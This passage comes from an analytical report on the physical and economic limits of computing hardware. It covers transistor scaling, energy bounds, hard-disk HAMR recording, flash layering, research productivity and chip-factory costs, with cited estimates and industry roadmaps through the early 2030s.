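When the channel gets very short, the drain's electric field reaches into it and partly opens it, regardless of the gate voltage. The traditional remedy was a thinner insulator, which strengthens the gate's influence. Markov notes that this layer was down to about 0.5 nanometres, or a few atoms, by the 22-nanometre node. Electrons leak through a layer that thin, and a few missing atoms change how the transistor behaves.

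Engineers therefore changed the shape of the channel. In the older, flat transistor, the gate touches only the top of the channel. In a FinFET, which Intel brought into mass production around 2012, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, so the gate can shut the channel off without such a thin insulator. The leakage currents in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) imply that a chip the size of Nvidia's H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage with flat transistors and about 0.01 watts with the best fins. Fast chips leak far more than 0.01 watts, because their designers use some of the improvement to lower the threshold voltage and gain speed.

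Samsung, Intel and TSMC have since moved to nanosheets, which are thin, horizontal strips of silicon stacked with the gate around all four sides of each. This allows a shorter channel for the same leakage. Several stacked sheets also carry more current than one in the same area, and designers can choose their width freely, whereas with fins they can only add or remove whole fins. Because the gate already surrounds the channel, further gains have to come from thinner sheets, other materials or stacking.

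### Wires and power delivery

Unlike transistors, wires do not get faster as they shrink. If every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of k, its cross-section falls by k² and its length by only k, so its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, so its delay, which is proportional to resistance times capacitance, stays the same. A wire that crosses the whole chip gets thinner but no shorter, so its delay doubles with each generation. In very thin wires, electrons also scatter off the rough edges, which increases the resistance further.

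Designers responded by adding layers of wiring, going from four in 2000 to as many as 16 by 2014, with thick, fast wires at the top for long distances. They also break up long wires with repeaters, small circuits that strengthen the signal. Markov reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of logic gates in high-performance chips, and that wires and repeaters together used 30 to 60 percent of the energy.

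The wires that supply power have a related problem. At 0.7 volts, a 1,100-watt processor draws about 1,600 amperes. For the supply path to lose no more than 5 percent of the voltage, its total resistance must be below about 22 millionths of an ohm. In most chips, this current reaches the transistors through the same layers of fine wiring that carry the signals.

Backside power delivery, which Intel uses in its 18A node and TSMC plans for A16, moves the power supply to thick wires underneath the transistors. The current takes a shorter path with less resistance, and the front of the chip has more room for signal wires, which is one reason for A16's gain in density. A manufacturer can make this gain only once. It also has to grind the wafer very thin and build on both sides of it, and the transistors are harder to cool because they sit between two layers of wiring.

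### On-chip memory

Random differences between transistors keep SRAM from shrinking as fast as logic. These differences get about 40 percent larger each time the transistors' area halves. A logic circuit averages some of them out over a chain of many transistors, but each memory cell has to work by itself. A 50-megabyte memory has 400 million cells, so a fault that affects one cell in ten million would spoil 40 cells.

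Manufacturers add spare cells and error correction to the memory, and often run it at a higher voltage than the logic, which uses more energy. Fins and nanosheets helped because they need fewer impurity atoms in the channel, and the random placement of those atoms was a large source of the differences between transistors. Moving part of the memory to a separate chip made on an older node, as AMD has done, saves money but doesn't make the cells smaller.

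### Heat and stacking

An H100 produces up to 700 watts of heat, and its main chip measures 8.14 square centimetres. Even allowing for the power used by its separate memory, the chip gives off around ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to reduce the heat, and Markov cites circuits that run near the threshold voltage and use a hundredth of the energy. But these circuits are slow, so it takes many more of them to do the same work.

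Stacking chips saves energy and time because signals travel shorter distances. Ho and colleagues list about 0.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for sending a bit across a chip, and 1 to 10 picojoules for sending it to another chip in the usual way. The gain in speed is limited. Markov applies a 1988 result by Fisher on computers whose parts communicate at finite speed. Under its lower bounds, a calculation that needs at least a million steps on a flat computer could take as few as about 32,000 on a three-dimensional one, but only with an unlimited number of layers.

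Heat is the main drawback of stacking. Two layers of active logic produce twice as much heat over the same area, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other. Manufacturers therefore prefer to stack memory, which runs cooler. They are also developing ways to build one transistor directly on top of another. Standard chips pair transistors of two opposite types, so stacking each pair could cut the area of logic by up to about half without stacking whole chips.

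### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The entropy (a measure of the number of possible states) that the bit loses has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

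Ho and colleagues' figures for present hardware are far above it.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from separate memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

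Part of the gap between today's transistors and Landauer's bound is unavoidable in a reliable computer. In a simple model, thermal motion flips a bit with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between 0 and 1. With a barrier equal to Landauer's bound, kT ln 2, the bit flips half the time. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so limiting it to one such error a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, or 92 times Landauer's bound.

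The rest comes from how engineers build circuits. An ordinary circuit turns all the energy stored in its gates and wires into heat, and it needs a high supply voltage to run fast. An arithmetic operation also switches many transistors. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the bound. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that have done so at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they do not seem to scale up.

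### Limits of physics and limits of designs

Markov's review covers limits from manufacturing, energy, space, design effort and algorithms, and concludes that most of the fundamental ones are too loose to matter in practice. He cites two estimates, based on constants such as the speed of light, that would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 or 600 years. The industry's roadmap projected another 10 to 20 years. Atomic spacing sets a tighter limit of roughly one device per square nanometre in a single layer. An H100 has one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres, so density could still increase by a factor of roughly 10,000 before reaching that limit.

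Engineers have passed several limits that assumed a particular design. The 69-nanometre limit on printing assumed a single exposure. According to industry forecasts in the early 2000s, leakage would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade, but a 2014 measurement found it was below 2 percent. Ho and colleagues also mention a prediction that 2005 technology could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule, while the H100's peak is about 96 billion.

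Forecasters have been too optimistic as well. In its roadmap, the industry once predicted that processors at the 45-nanometre node would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. The 60-millivolt limit on switching has held for ordinary transistors since Dennard and colleagues drew attention to the problem. The limit follows from the temperature and the way these transistors work, so a better insulator or a new shape can bring a transistor closer to it but not past it.

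### How much efficiency conventional chips can still gain

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach. They add up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²,

where Q is the energy per switch, N the number of transistors that switch (with one wire for each), c the capacitance per metre of wire, L the length of each wire and V the voltage. They found leakage small enough to ignore. For every quantity they chose a range, then drew values from all the ranges many times.

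| Quantity | Range for an ideal future chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get the figure for 16-bit numbers. This 16-bit figure is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

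The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, erase it as they compute, and keep memory separate from logic. Reversible, optical and analog computers could therefore exceed it. The estimate is generous even for the chips it covers, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out reading from memory, which uses far more energy.

The 207-fold figure also depends on the conversion between number formats. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs only 6.2 times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, not 16 times. If it uses 1,100 watts, it performs about 13 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, and the ceiling is about 370 times higher. At 16 bits, the B300 is about 1.45 times as efficient as the H100 of three years earlier, which implies a doubling time of more than five years, compared with 1.6 years in the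 longer record.

Much of the remaining gain requires better wires and lower voltages than the industry expects. Its 2022 roadmap projects that over about 15 years, wires will get only slightly shorter, their capacitance will stay the same, and voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts. With these values and 300 transistors switching per operation, the formula gives a ceiling about 19 times above the B300. The difference between 19 and 370 roughly shows how much depends on engineering that nobody has yet planned.

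A ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, compared with $30,000 for the processor. If processors became free, a dollar would buy about 11 times as much computing. With the 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, it would buy about 2,300 times as much. Any further improvement would need cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

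## Physical limits on magnetic disks and flash

A disk has to keep its bits for years without power, but the smaller a magnetised patch is, the more easily thermal motion reverses it. Disk makers can use a material that holds its magnetisation more firmly, but writing to it takes a stronger field, and the metals in write heads limit how strong that field can be. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) briefly heats the disk so that a weaker field can write to it. Flash makers had a different problem, too few electrons in each cell, and solved it by stacking cells in layers.

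### Grains and heat

The recording layer of a disk is a thin film of separate magnetic grains, mostly 8 or 9 nanometres across. Each grain is a single magnet with two stable directions. The head cannot pick out individual grains, so it magnetises a small area containing several of them. The boundary between two bits follows the irregular edges of the grains, which adds noise, though the noise matters less when each bit contains more grains.

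To reverse direction, a grain has to cross an energy barrier of K × V. V is its volume and K its anisotropy, the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetisation along its preferred axis. Thermal motion supplies energy in random amounts, typically around kT. The average time before a grain reverses is

τ = τ₀ × e^(KV/kT),

where τ₀ is about a nanosecond. Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording*, put the ratio KV/kT needed for ten years at about 40 in theory and at least 60 in practice. The margin allows for magnetic fields from elsewhere on the disk, among other things. It also helps with uneven grains, since a grain with two thirds of the average volume has a ratio of 40 when the average is 60. In experiments, Weller and Doerner saw magnetisation begin to decay at a ratio of about 35.

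If a disk maker halves the volume of grains that have a ratio of 60, the ratio falls to 30, and the average lifetime of a grain falls from about 3.6 billion years to three hours.

### Signal, stability and the write field

The maker could restore the ratio to 60 by doubling K. But the field needed to reverse a grain is 2K/M, where M is the material's magnetisation, so the write head would have to produce twice the field. Heads use iron-cobalt alloys, which reach at most 2.35 tesla. An iron-platinum alloy has such high anisotropy that a cube 3.3 nanometres on a side would be stable for ten years, but writing to it at room temperature takes more than 10 tesla.

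The maker could instead keep the grains as they are and use fewer of them for each bit. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, which in decibels varies with the logarithm of the number of grains, according to slides by the disk maker HGST (2014). Engineers call the conflict among low noise, stability and writability the trilemma of magnetic recording.

In practice, makers mostly used fewer grains per bit. *The Magnetic Hard Disk Drive* (Grochowski and Goglia, 2016) lists the number of grains per bit at different densities, and dividing a bit's area by that number gives the area per grain.

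| Density (billion bits per square inch) | Area of a bit (nm²) | Grains per bit | Area per grain (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,450 | 90 | 72 |
| 250 | 2,580 | 40 | 65 |
| 500 | 1,290 | 20 | 65 |
| 800 | 806 | 11 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 645 | 8 | 81 |
| 2,000 (projected) | 323 | 4 to 8 | 40 to 81 |

By these figures, grains did not shrink while density rose tenfold, so each bit had fewer grains. Better heads and signal processing compensated for this, but a bit needs at least one grain, so the number of grains per bit cannot fall much further.

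Earlier estimates of the limit were much too low. Weller and Doerner cite a prediction that heat would stop progress at about 40 billion bits per square inch, and the best disks of 2025 stored more than 50 times that.

### Perpendicular recording, shingled tracks and more platters

Engineers expected disks with bits magnetized along the surface to reach 100 to 200 billion bits per square inch. Makers began adopting perpendicular recording in 2005. In this design, a magnetically soft layer under the recording layer draws the head's field straight down through the grains, so the same head can write a material with higher anisotropy. By 2021, Seagate's densest perpendicular disks stored about 1.3 trillion bits per square inch, twelve times as many as its 2005 drives, partly because of shingling and better heads.

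Shingled recording makes tracks narrower than the write head. The head stays wide enough to produce a strong field, and each new track overlaps part of the previous one, leaving a strip just wide enough to read. Grochowski and Goglia put the gain in density at 15 percent. On Seagate's newest drives the gain is 10 percent, from 40 terabytes (TB) to 44 TB. But changing old data means rewriting a whole group of overlapping tracks, so shingling suits data that customers rarely change. Reading each track with more than one sensor, which helps cancel interference from neighbouring tracks, adds another 10 percent.

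Adding platters increases a drive's capacity without increasing its areal density. Helium is a seventh as dense as air, so the platters in a helium-filled drive shake less and can sit closer together. Western Digital sells a design with eleven platters, one more than Seagate uses, and Toshiba has shown one with twelve, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. The case has a standard height, so only a few more platters can be added.

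Shingling, extra sensors and two more platters together raise capacity by about 50 percent. In the mid-1990s, density alone grew by more than that every year.

### How heat-assisted recording works

A material's anisotropy falls as it gets hotter and disappears at its Curie temperature, which is about 480 °C for iron-platinum. A HAMR head carries a laser and a tiny metal antenna, the near-field transducer, which concentrates the light onto a smaller spot on the disk than any lens could. The spot heats to more than 400 °C, the head writes to it, and it cools again, all within nanoseconds. Once cool, the grains hold their direction firmly. HAMR lets makers choose a material for its stability at room temperature and still write to it with an ordinary magnetic field.

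Richter and colleagues found that heat also causes errors during writing. If a grain has time to settle, the chance that it ends up pointing the wrong way is

1 / (1 + e^(2E/kT)),

where E is the energy with which the head's field holds it in the right direction. In ordinary recording, a grain with a stability ratio of 60 has an E of at least 120 kT, so such errors practically never happen. Iron-platinum needs about 14 tesla near absolute zero, seven times what a 2-tesla head provides. To make use of its higher anisotropy, the maker shrinks the grains sevenfold, which divides E by 7. Near the Curie temperature the grain's own magnetisation is also about seven times weaker, and the temperature is 2.5 times as high. That leaves

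120 / (7 × 7 × 2.5) ≈ 1,

and about one grain in eight points the wrong way.

Larger grains reduce the errors. For an error rate of 1 percent, Richter and colleagues calculate that pure iron-platinum grains need a stability ratio of 171, nearly three times the ratio needed for storage alone. They estimate a maximum density of about 20 trillion bits per square inch, 9.4 times the best density of 2025. This estimate, which they call optimistic, assumes one grain per bit, a 1 percent error rate and an improved iron-platinum alloy.

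### From the first HAMR announcements to 44 TB drives

Mark Kryder presented the paper "Magnetic recording beyond the superparamagnetic limit" in 2000, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023*. The superparamagnetic limit is the point at which heat reverses the magnetization of the grains. Seagate issued its first big press release about HAMR in 2002, according to David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog (2020). In 2009 a Seagate roadmap projected that HAMR drives were one year away, and Rosenthal observed in *HAMR-ing Home My Point* (2019) that they had been projected to be a year away ever since.

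The delay probably had several causes. HAMR needs a new recording material, a new head, and a new lubricant and protective coating for the disk, all of which must survive repeated heating. Grochowski and Goglia also note that the laser triples the mass of the slider, the part that holds the head just above the surface.

In 2020 Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, promised 20 TB HAMR drives that December and forecast 50 TB for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate*. But Rosenthal reports on DSHR's Blog (2025) that HAMR drives did not go on general sale until December 2024, with a capacity of 32 TB. Seagate had shipped more than a million HAMR drives by June 2025, according to its article *The nanomarvels enabling the AI era* (2025).

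In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced that two large cloud companies had approved its next generation of drives, which hold up to 44 TB on ten platters, and that it was shipping them in volume. By July, HAMR made up 40 percent of the capacity Seagate shipped in large data-centre drives, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Production on this scale is much stronger evidence that HAMR works than any of the earlier announcements.

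### Seagate's plan for 10 TB per disk

Seagate's laboratory results are well ahead of its products. In 2024 its engineers stored 6.5 TB on one disk. They later reached 6.9 TB, a capacity Seagate does not plan to sell until 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate achieves a whopping 6.9TB storage capacity per platter in its laboratory*. Such results come from favourable conditions. *Technology Breakthroughs in Mass Capacity Storage* (Craton and Schipper, 2024) describes an earlier result of more than 5 TB from a test stand "with aggressively scaled dimensions and clearances". A product also has to work with 20 heads for five years.

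Seagate expects to demonstrate 10 TB per disk by 2028 and to have customers testing 100 TB drives around 2032. It says products usually follow a demonstration by five years, so drives with 10 TB disks would arrive by 2033. If the record density of 2025 is that of Seagate's 3.6 TB disks, 10 TB per disk is about 6 trillion bits per square inch, less than a third of the limit Richter and colleagues calculated.

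In the talk *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Seagate researcher Trantham (2026) lists the obstacles to denser disks. The head has to fly closer to the disk, which requires a smoother surface and a thinner lubricant. The sensor that reads the bits has to shrink, but a smaller sensor is noisier and harder to manufacture. The grains also have to shrink, but very small iron-platinum grains lose some of their magnetisation and anisotropy. Their Curie temperatures also vary more, so the same temperature doesn't suit every grain.

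### Patterned and multi-level disks

Patterned media would give each bit its own island of magnetic material. With regular islands, one grain can store a bit that would otherwise need several, so the grain can be larger and more stable. By 2012, researchers had demonstrated nearly a trillion bits per square inch by combining patterned media with heating. Making the islands cheaply is difficult. At the density of 2025, they would be about 17 nanometres apart, closer than an ordinary EUV machine can print in one exposure. At 20 trillion bits per square inch, they would be less than 6 nanometres apart. Makers would probably have to stamp copies from a master or use materials that arrange themselves into patterns. Grochowski and Goglia judged mass production improbable. Trantham suggests disks with more regular but unpatterned grains as an intermediate step, but says these also still need a cheap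 process.

Multi-level recording would stack magnetic layers so that one spot has three or more states instead of two. With four states, the same area would hold twice as much data. The head would have to write each layer without disturbing the others and then tell the combined signals apart. Trantham presents both ideas as possible ways to reach 10 TB or more per disk, so Seagate may need at least one of them to complete its roadmap.

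### Western Digital's and Toshiba's plans

Western Digital dropped HAMR in 2017 in favour of microwaves, which also make grains easier to reverse, and expected its first microwave product in 2019. By mid-2020 it was selling only a stopgap it calls ePMR, a version of perpendicular recording in which an electric current in the head assists writing. Western Digital (2026) plans to develop ePMR and HAMR in parallel. Its 40 TB drive combines ePMR with shingling, with volume production scheduled for the second half of 2026. The company intends to reach 60 TB with ePMR by using parts developed for HAMR, although NAND Research's *Research Note* says people had thought 36 TB was about the limit.

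| Company | Technology | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | HAMR | 44 TB | shipping since March 2026 |
| Western Digital | ePMR, shingled | 40 TB | second half of 2026 |
| Seagate | HAMR | 50 TB | 2028 |
| Western Digital | HAMR | 100 TB | 2029 |
| Toshiba | | 65 TB, then 100 TB | 2030 and beyond |
| Seagate | HAMR | 100 TB | about 2032 |

Toshiba's plan comes from *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* (Shilov, 2026). Western Digital's date for 100 TB is the least believable in the table. The company does not expect to increase HAMR production until 2027, yet it plans to reach 100 TB three years before Seagate, which already sells HAMR drives in volume. More platters may explain part of the difference, because Western Digital is also developing a drive with a second set of arms that leaves room for them.

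### Layers and charge levels in flash

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra, insulated layer that traps electrons. Trapped electrons raise the threshold voltage, the voltage needed to turn the transistor on, and the chip reads the cell by testing this voltage. The chip writes to the cell by forcing electrons through the insulator with around 20 volts.

Until about 2013, flash makers increased density by shrinking the cells on a flat chip. When cells were about 15 nanometres wide, each held only about a hundred electrons. Losing a few could change the data, and neighbouring cells disturbed each other. Makers then began stacking cells vertically. They lay down alternating layers of conductor and insulator, etch narrow holes through the whole stack, and line each hole with a charge-trapping layer and a silicon channel. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. Because adding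 layers increased density, the cells could be larger again and hold more electrons. Samsung started with 24 layers in 2013, and the tallest chips now have more than 300.

Manufacturers also store several bits in each cell by distinguishing more levels of charge. Storing n bits takes 2^n levels, so each added bit leaves less room for error, and it also raises capacity by a smaller percentage than the one before. The last column below assumes a cell that holds up to 100 electrons.

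| Bits per cell | Levels | Capacity gained from the last bit | Electrons between levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 33 |
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 33% | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 25% | 3 |

Writing also wears cells out, because each pass of electrons damages the insulator and lets charge leak or get stuck. A one-bit cell survives roughly 100,000 rewrites and a four-bit cell roughly 1,000, mainly because the four-bit cell's charge levels are closer together and tolerate less damage. Most large flash drives store three or four bits per cell, and going from four bits to five would add only 25% more capacity.

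There is more room left to add layers, but the holes through them get harder to etch as the stack gets taller. If each layer and its insulation are together 40 nanometres thick, 300 layers make a stack 12 micrometres high, and a hole 100 nanometres wide is 120 times as deep as it is wide. Such holes tend to narrow or bend towards the bottom. Makers therefore build the stack in two or three sections and etch each one separately, which repeats some of the most expensive steps and requires the holes in each section to line up with those in the next. The current that reads a cell must also pass through every other cell in the same column, so it weakens as the column gets longer. Thinner layers would shorten the column but bring neighbouring cells closer together.

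The savings from each added layer shrink as well. Suppose the parts of a chip that don't depend on height cost F and each layer costs c. With L layers, the cost per layer of cells is

(F + L × c) / L.

If F equals the cost of 100 layers, going from 100 to 200 layers reduces the cost per bit by 25 percent, but going from 200 to 400 reduces it by only 17 percent. The cost can never fall below c unless the layers get cheaper or hold more bits.

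### Could disk density speed up again?

Density growth sped up in the 1990s when new read heads removed the main obstacle of the time. HAMR could have a similar effect because it removes the limit on the write field. According to 鲍, Mosley said in October that the step from 4 to 5 TB per disk was going better than expected and that 6 TB should follow fairly soon.

Even Seagate's plan is modest by past standards. Going from 4.4 TB per disk in 2026 to 10 TB in 2032 requires growth of 15 percent a year, a doubling every five years. That is faster than the 8.5 percent a year since 2012, but far below the 41 percent needed to double every two years. The roadmap in Trantham's talk ends at "80+ TB" per drive in 2033. If Seagate reaches only 80 TB by then, still with ten disks per drive, density will have grown by 9 percent a year, hardly faster than since 2012.

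Rosenthal distrusts such plans: "Only the good Dr. Pangloss believes industry roadmaps." He is less sceptical of disks themselves, and in *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) he points out that people have long predicted their end and keep being wrong. HAMR's history gives good reason to distrust the roadmap's dates, though more for 10 TB per disk than for the next step or two, which refine a product already in mass production.

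Bigger drives also give buyers fewer reads per second for each terabyte. Craton and Schipper assume that a drive of any size can do 84 random reads per second when it handles one request at a time. That is 5.3 reads per second for each terabyte of a 16 TB drive, but 1.7 for a 50 TB drive. Trantham says the leading cloud companies have arranged their software so that this lower rate does not limit them. Western Digital's work on faster drives suggests that it does matter to some customers.

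Growth of 10 to 15 percent a year over the next several years therefore seems more likely than a return to the rates of the 1990s. A return to 41 percent could not last long in any case, because in about six and a half years disks would reach the limit of 20 trillion bits per square inch that Richter and colleagues calculated.

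## The rising cost of keeping the trends going

Transistor counts grew at a nearly constant rate for decades because chip makers kept increasing what they spent on research and factories. Doubling the count now takes at least 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the newest factories cost up to about $25 billion each. Three companies can still make the most advanced chips, and they increasingly depend on AI companies to pay for the next generation.

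### Researchers per doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a quantity growing exponentially. They define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

They calculate the growth rate by assuming that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout. They estimate the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have paid for. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

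Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Since transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, which halves it about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the researchers of 2014 would have doubled transistor counts every six weeks.

Some of this research had other aims, such as better memory chips or lower power use. Bloom and colleagues therefore also weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. With this weighting, research productivity fell 8-fold instead of 18-fold. Another way of adding up the companies gives a 26-fold fall. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

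A second problem is that researchers may duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. If output rises only with the 3/4 power of their number, the 18-fold increase counts as about 9-fold. Missing data on early companies would exaggerate the fall in productivity, so Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since disappeared. They also argue that ideas borrowed from other fields would raise measured productivity, and so cannot explain why it fell. But borrowing could help explain the fall if chip makers borrowed more in the early years than later.

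Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the use of exponential growth as the baseline. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. On that view, needing 25 times as many researchers (the figure it uses) is hardly surprising, since each researcher adds over a million times as much density. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the right question for judging forecasts, because forecasts extrapolate exponential growth.

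If research spending had stopped growing in 2014 and research productivity had kept falling at the same rate, the doubling time would have risen from two years to four within about a decade. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast because companies expanded research so quickly and used up the easier ideas. If so, the doubling time would have risen less under constant spending.

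### Factories and the firms that can afford them

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises by 19 percent a year. The actual rise has been slower. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put it at 11 percent a year over 25 years (doubling every 6.6 years), or 13 percent (doubling every 5.7 years) including the cost of developing the manufacturing process.

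One estimate put the cost of a next-generation factory at $7 billion in 2017. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the money would probably build four or more factories (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), which is at most about $25 billion each. The 2017 cost would have risen to $33 billion by 2026 under Rock's law, or to between $18 billion and $21 billion if it grew 11 to 13 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because the Arizona plan includes packaging plants, factories differ in size, and building in the United States costs TSMC more.

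An expensive factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them. But from 1996 to 2016, chip sales grew by only 5 percent a year, so companies could keep up with their rising fixed costs only by taking customers from competitors. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. If the companies in each period had been equal in size, the market share of each remaining company would have grown by 14 percent a year, enough to cover the gap between the growth in fixed costs and the growth in sales. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, then stopped developing the next node, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

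New companies find it hard to enter chipmaking even with plenty of money. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called TeraFab and are negotiating with TSMC about working together, but TSMC insists on running any shared factory itself.

The hard disk industry consolidated similarly, from dozens of manufacturers in the 1980s to only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba today. HAMR took over twenty years to get from the laboratory to general sale, and a small disk maker could not have funded the research for that long without a product. Consolidation keeps such research affordable but weakens the competition that would pass the savings on to buyers, as Seagate's recent margins suggest.

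### TSMC's decision to wait for High NA

Cost can delay the adoption of a technology that already works. TSMC's April 2026 roadmap has no node through 2029 that needs High NA lithography machines, the newest machines for printing finer patterns. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told Tom's Hardware that TSMC's engineers kept finding ways to do without the machines, which are "very, very expensive". Each costs about $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

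TSMC could easily afford High NA EUV machines. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten in operation worldwide in September and three more on the way. All thirteen would cost about $5 billion, a twelfth of what TSMC is investing in 2026. TSMC already has some for research, as Wei told shareholders in June (TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家：台積電已購入 High-NA EUV 進行研發，只是暫不投入量產* (2026)). To be worth using in mass production, a High NA exposure has to cost less than the several ordinary exposures it replaces, including the extra processing between them.

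Large AI chips make this harder. With today's 6-inch masks, a High NA machine prints only about half the area that an ordinary machine does in one exposure, so a chip of maximum size has to be stitched together from two exposures. In September, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines, started an initiative to move to 12-inch masks, aiming for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TSMC intends to start using High NA in mass production in 2030, with the 6-inch masks (TSMC, 2026). Wei said in October that the technology would be mature by then and its cost low enough (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

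Intel made the opposite choice and already uses High NA for some layers of a laptop processor. It also plans to use the machines for its next major node, starting in 2027 or 2028, so it needs practice with them sooner than TSMC does.

### Shared targets and learning from output

One explanation for the steady growth is that companies treated the trend as a target. A new node needs new machines, masks, coatings and design software, mostly from different companies, and none of these products is much use until the others are ready. An agreed date lets them all invest at the same time. For many years chip makers and their suppliers set such dates in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 12-inch mask initiative does the same on a smaller scale, and Samsung has joined it, according to ASML (2026).

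The other explanation is that companies learn by producing. In this account, known as Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles:

cost = a × X^(−b),

where X is that total, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast companies learn. If X grows at a steady logarithmic rate g, cost falls at the steady rate b × g. Learning therefore produces the same straight line on a logarithmic graph as a target tied to the calendar, which makes the two hard to separate statistically. They give different predictions only when the growth of output changes.

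The history of the roadmaps partly supports the first explanation. Chip makers moved together from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the 1990s, after recognising the pattern. But shared targets did not get processors to 10 gigahertz or keep disk density growing by 20 percent a year. The chip roadmap's final report, in 2016, acknowledged that shrinking transistors should no longer set the requirements for every kind of chip. By then the cost per transistor had already stopped falling for most designers, so losing the common target cannot have started the slowdown.

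Learning from production experience does not explain the record by itself either. If it were the main source of progress, companies would not have needed 18 times as much research. The AI boom provides another test, because it has sharply increased output. TSMC expects to double its yearly output of N2 chips in 2027, yet it plans for A14, the next full node, to be only 1.2 times as dense as N2. This is weak evidence so far, because TSMC says a new node takes five to seven years to develop and bring into mass production, so work on A14 began before most of the boom. Nodes that arrive after 2030 will be a better test.

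The evidence best fits the view that targets set the timing and growing sales paid for the research. Thompson and Spanuth describe the funding as a cycle in which better processors attract more buyers, whose purchases pay for the next improvement. The cycle slows if either the improvements or the new buyers run out.

### Whether AI can pay for further progress

AI companies are the new buyers. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones, once its largest market, brought in 21 percent. In July, TSMC raised its investment plan for the year from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. In October, it kept that plan but raised its sales growth forecast for the year to 44 percent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts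 expect it to invest $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, as 张 reports.

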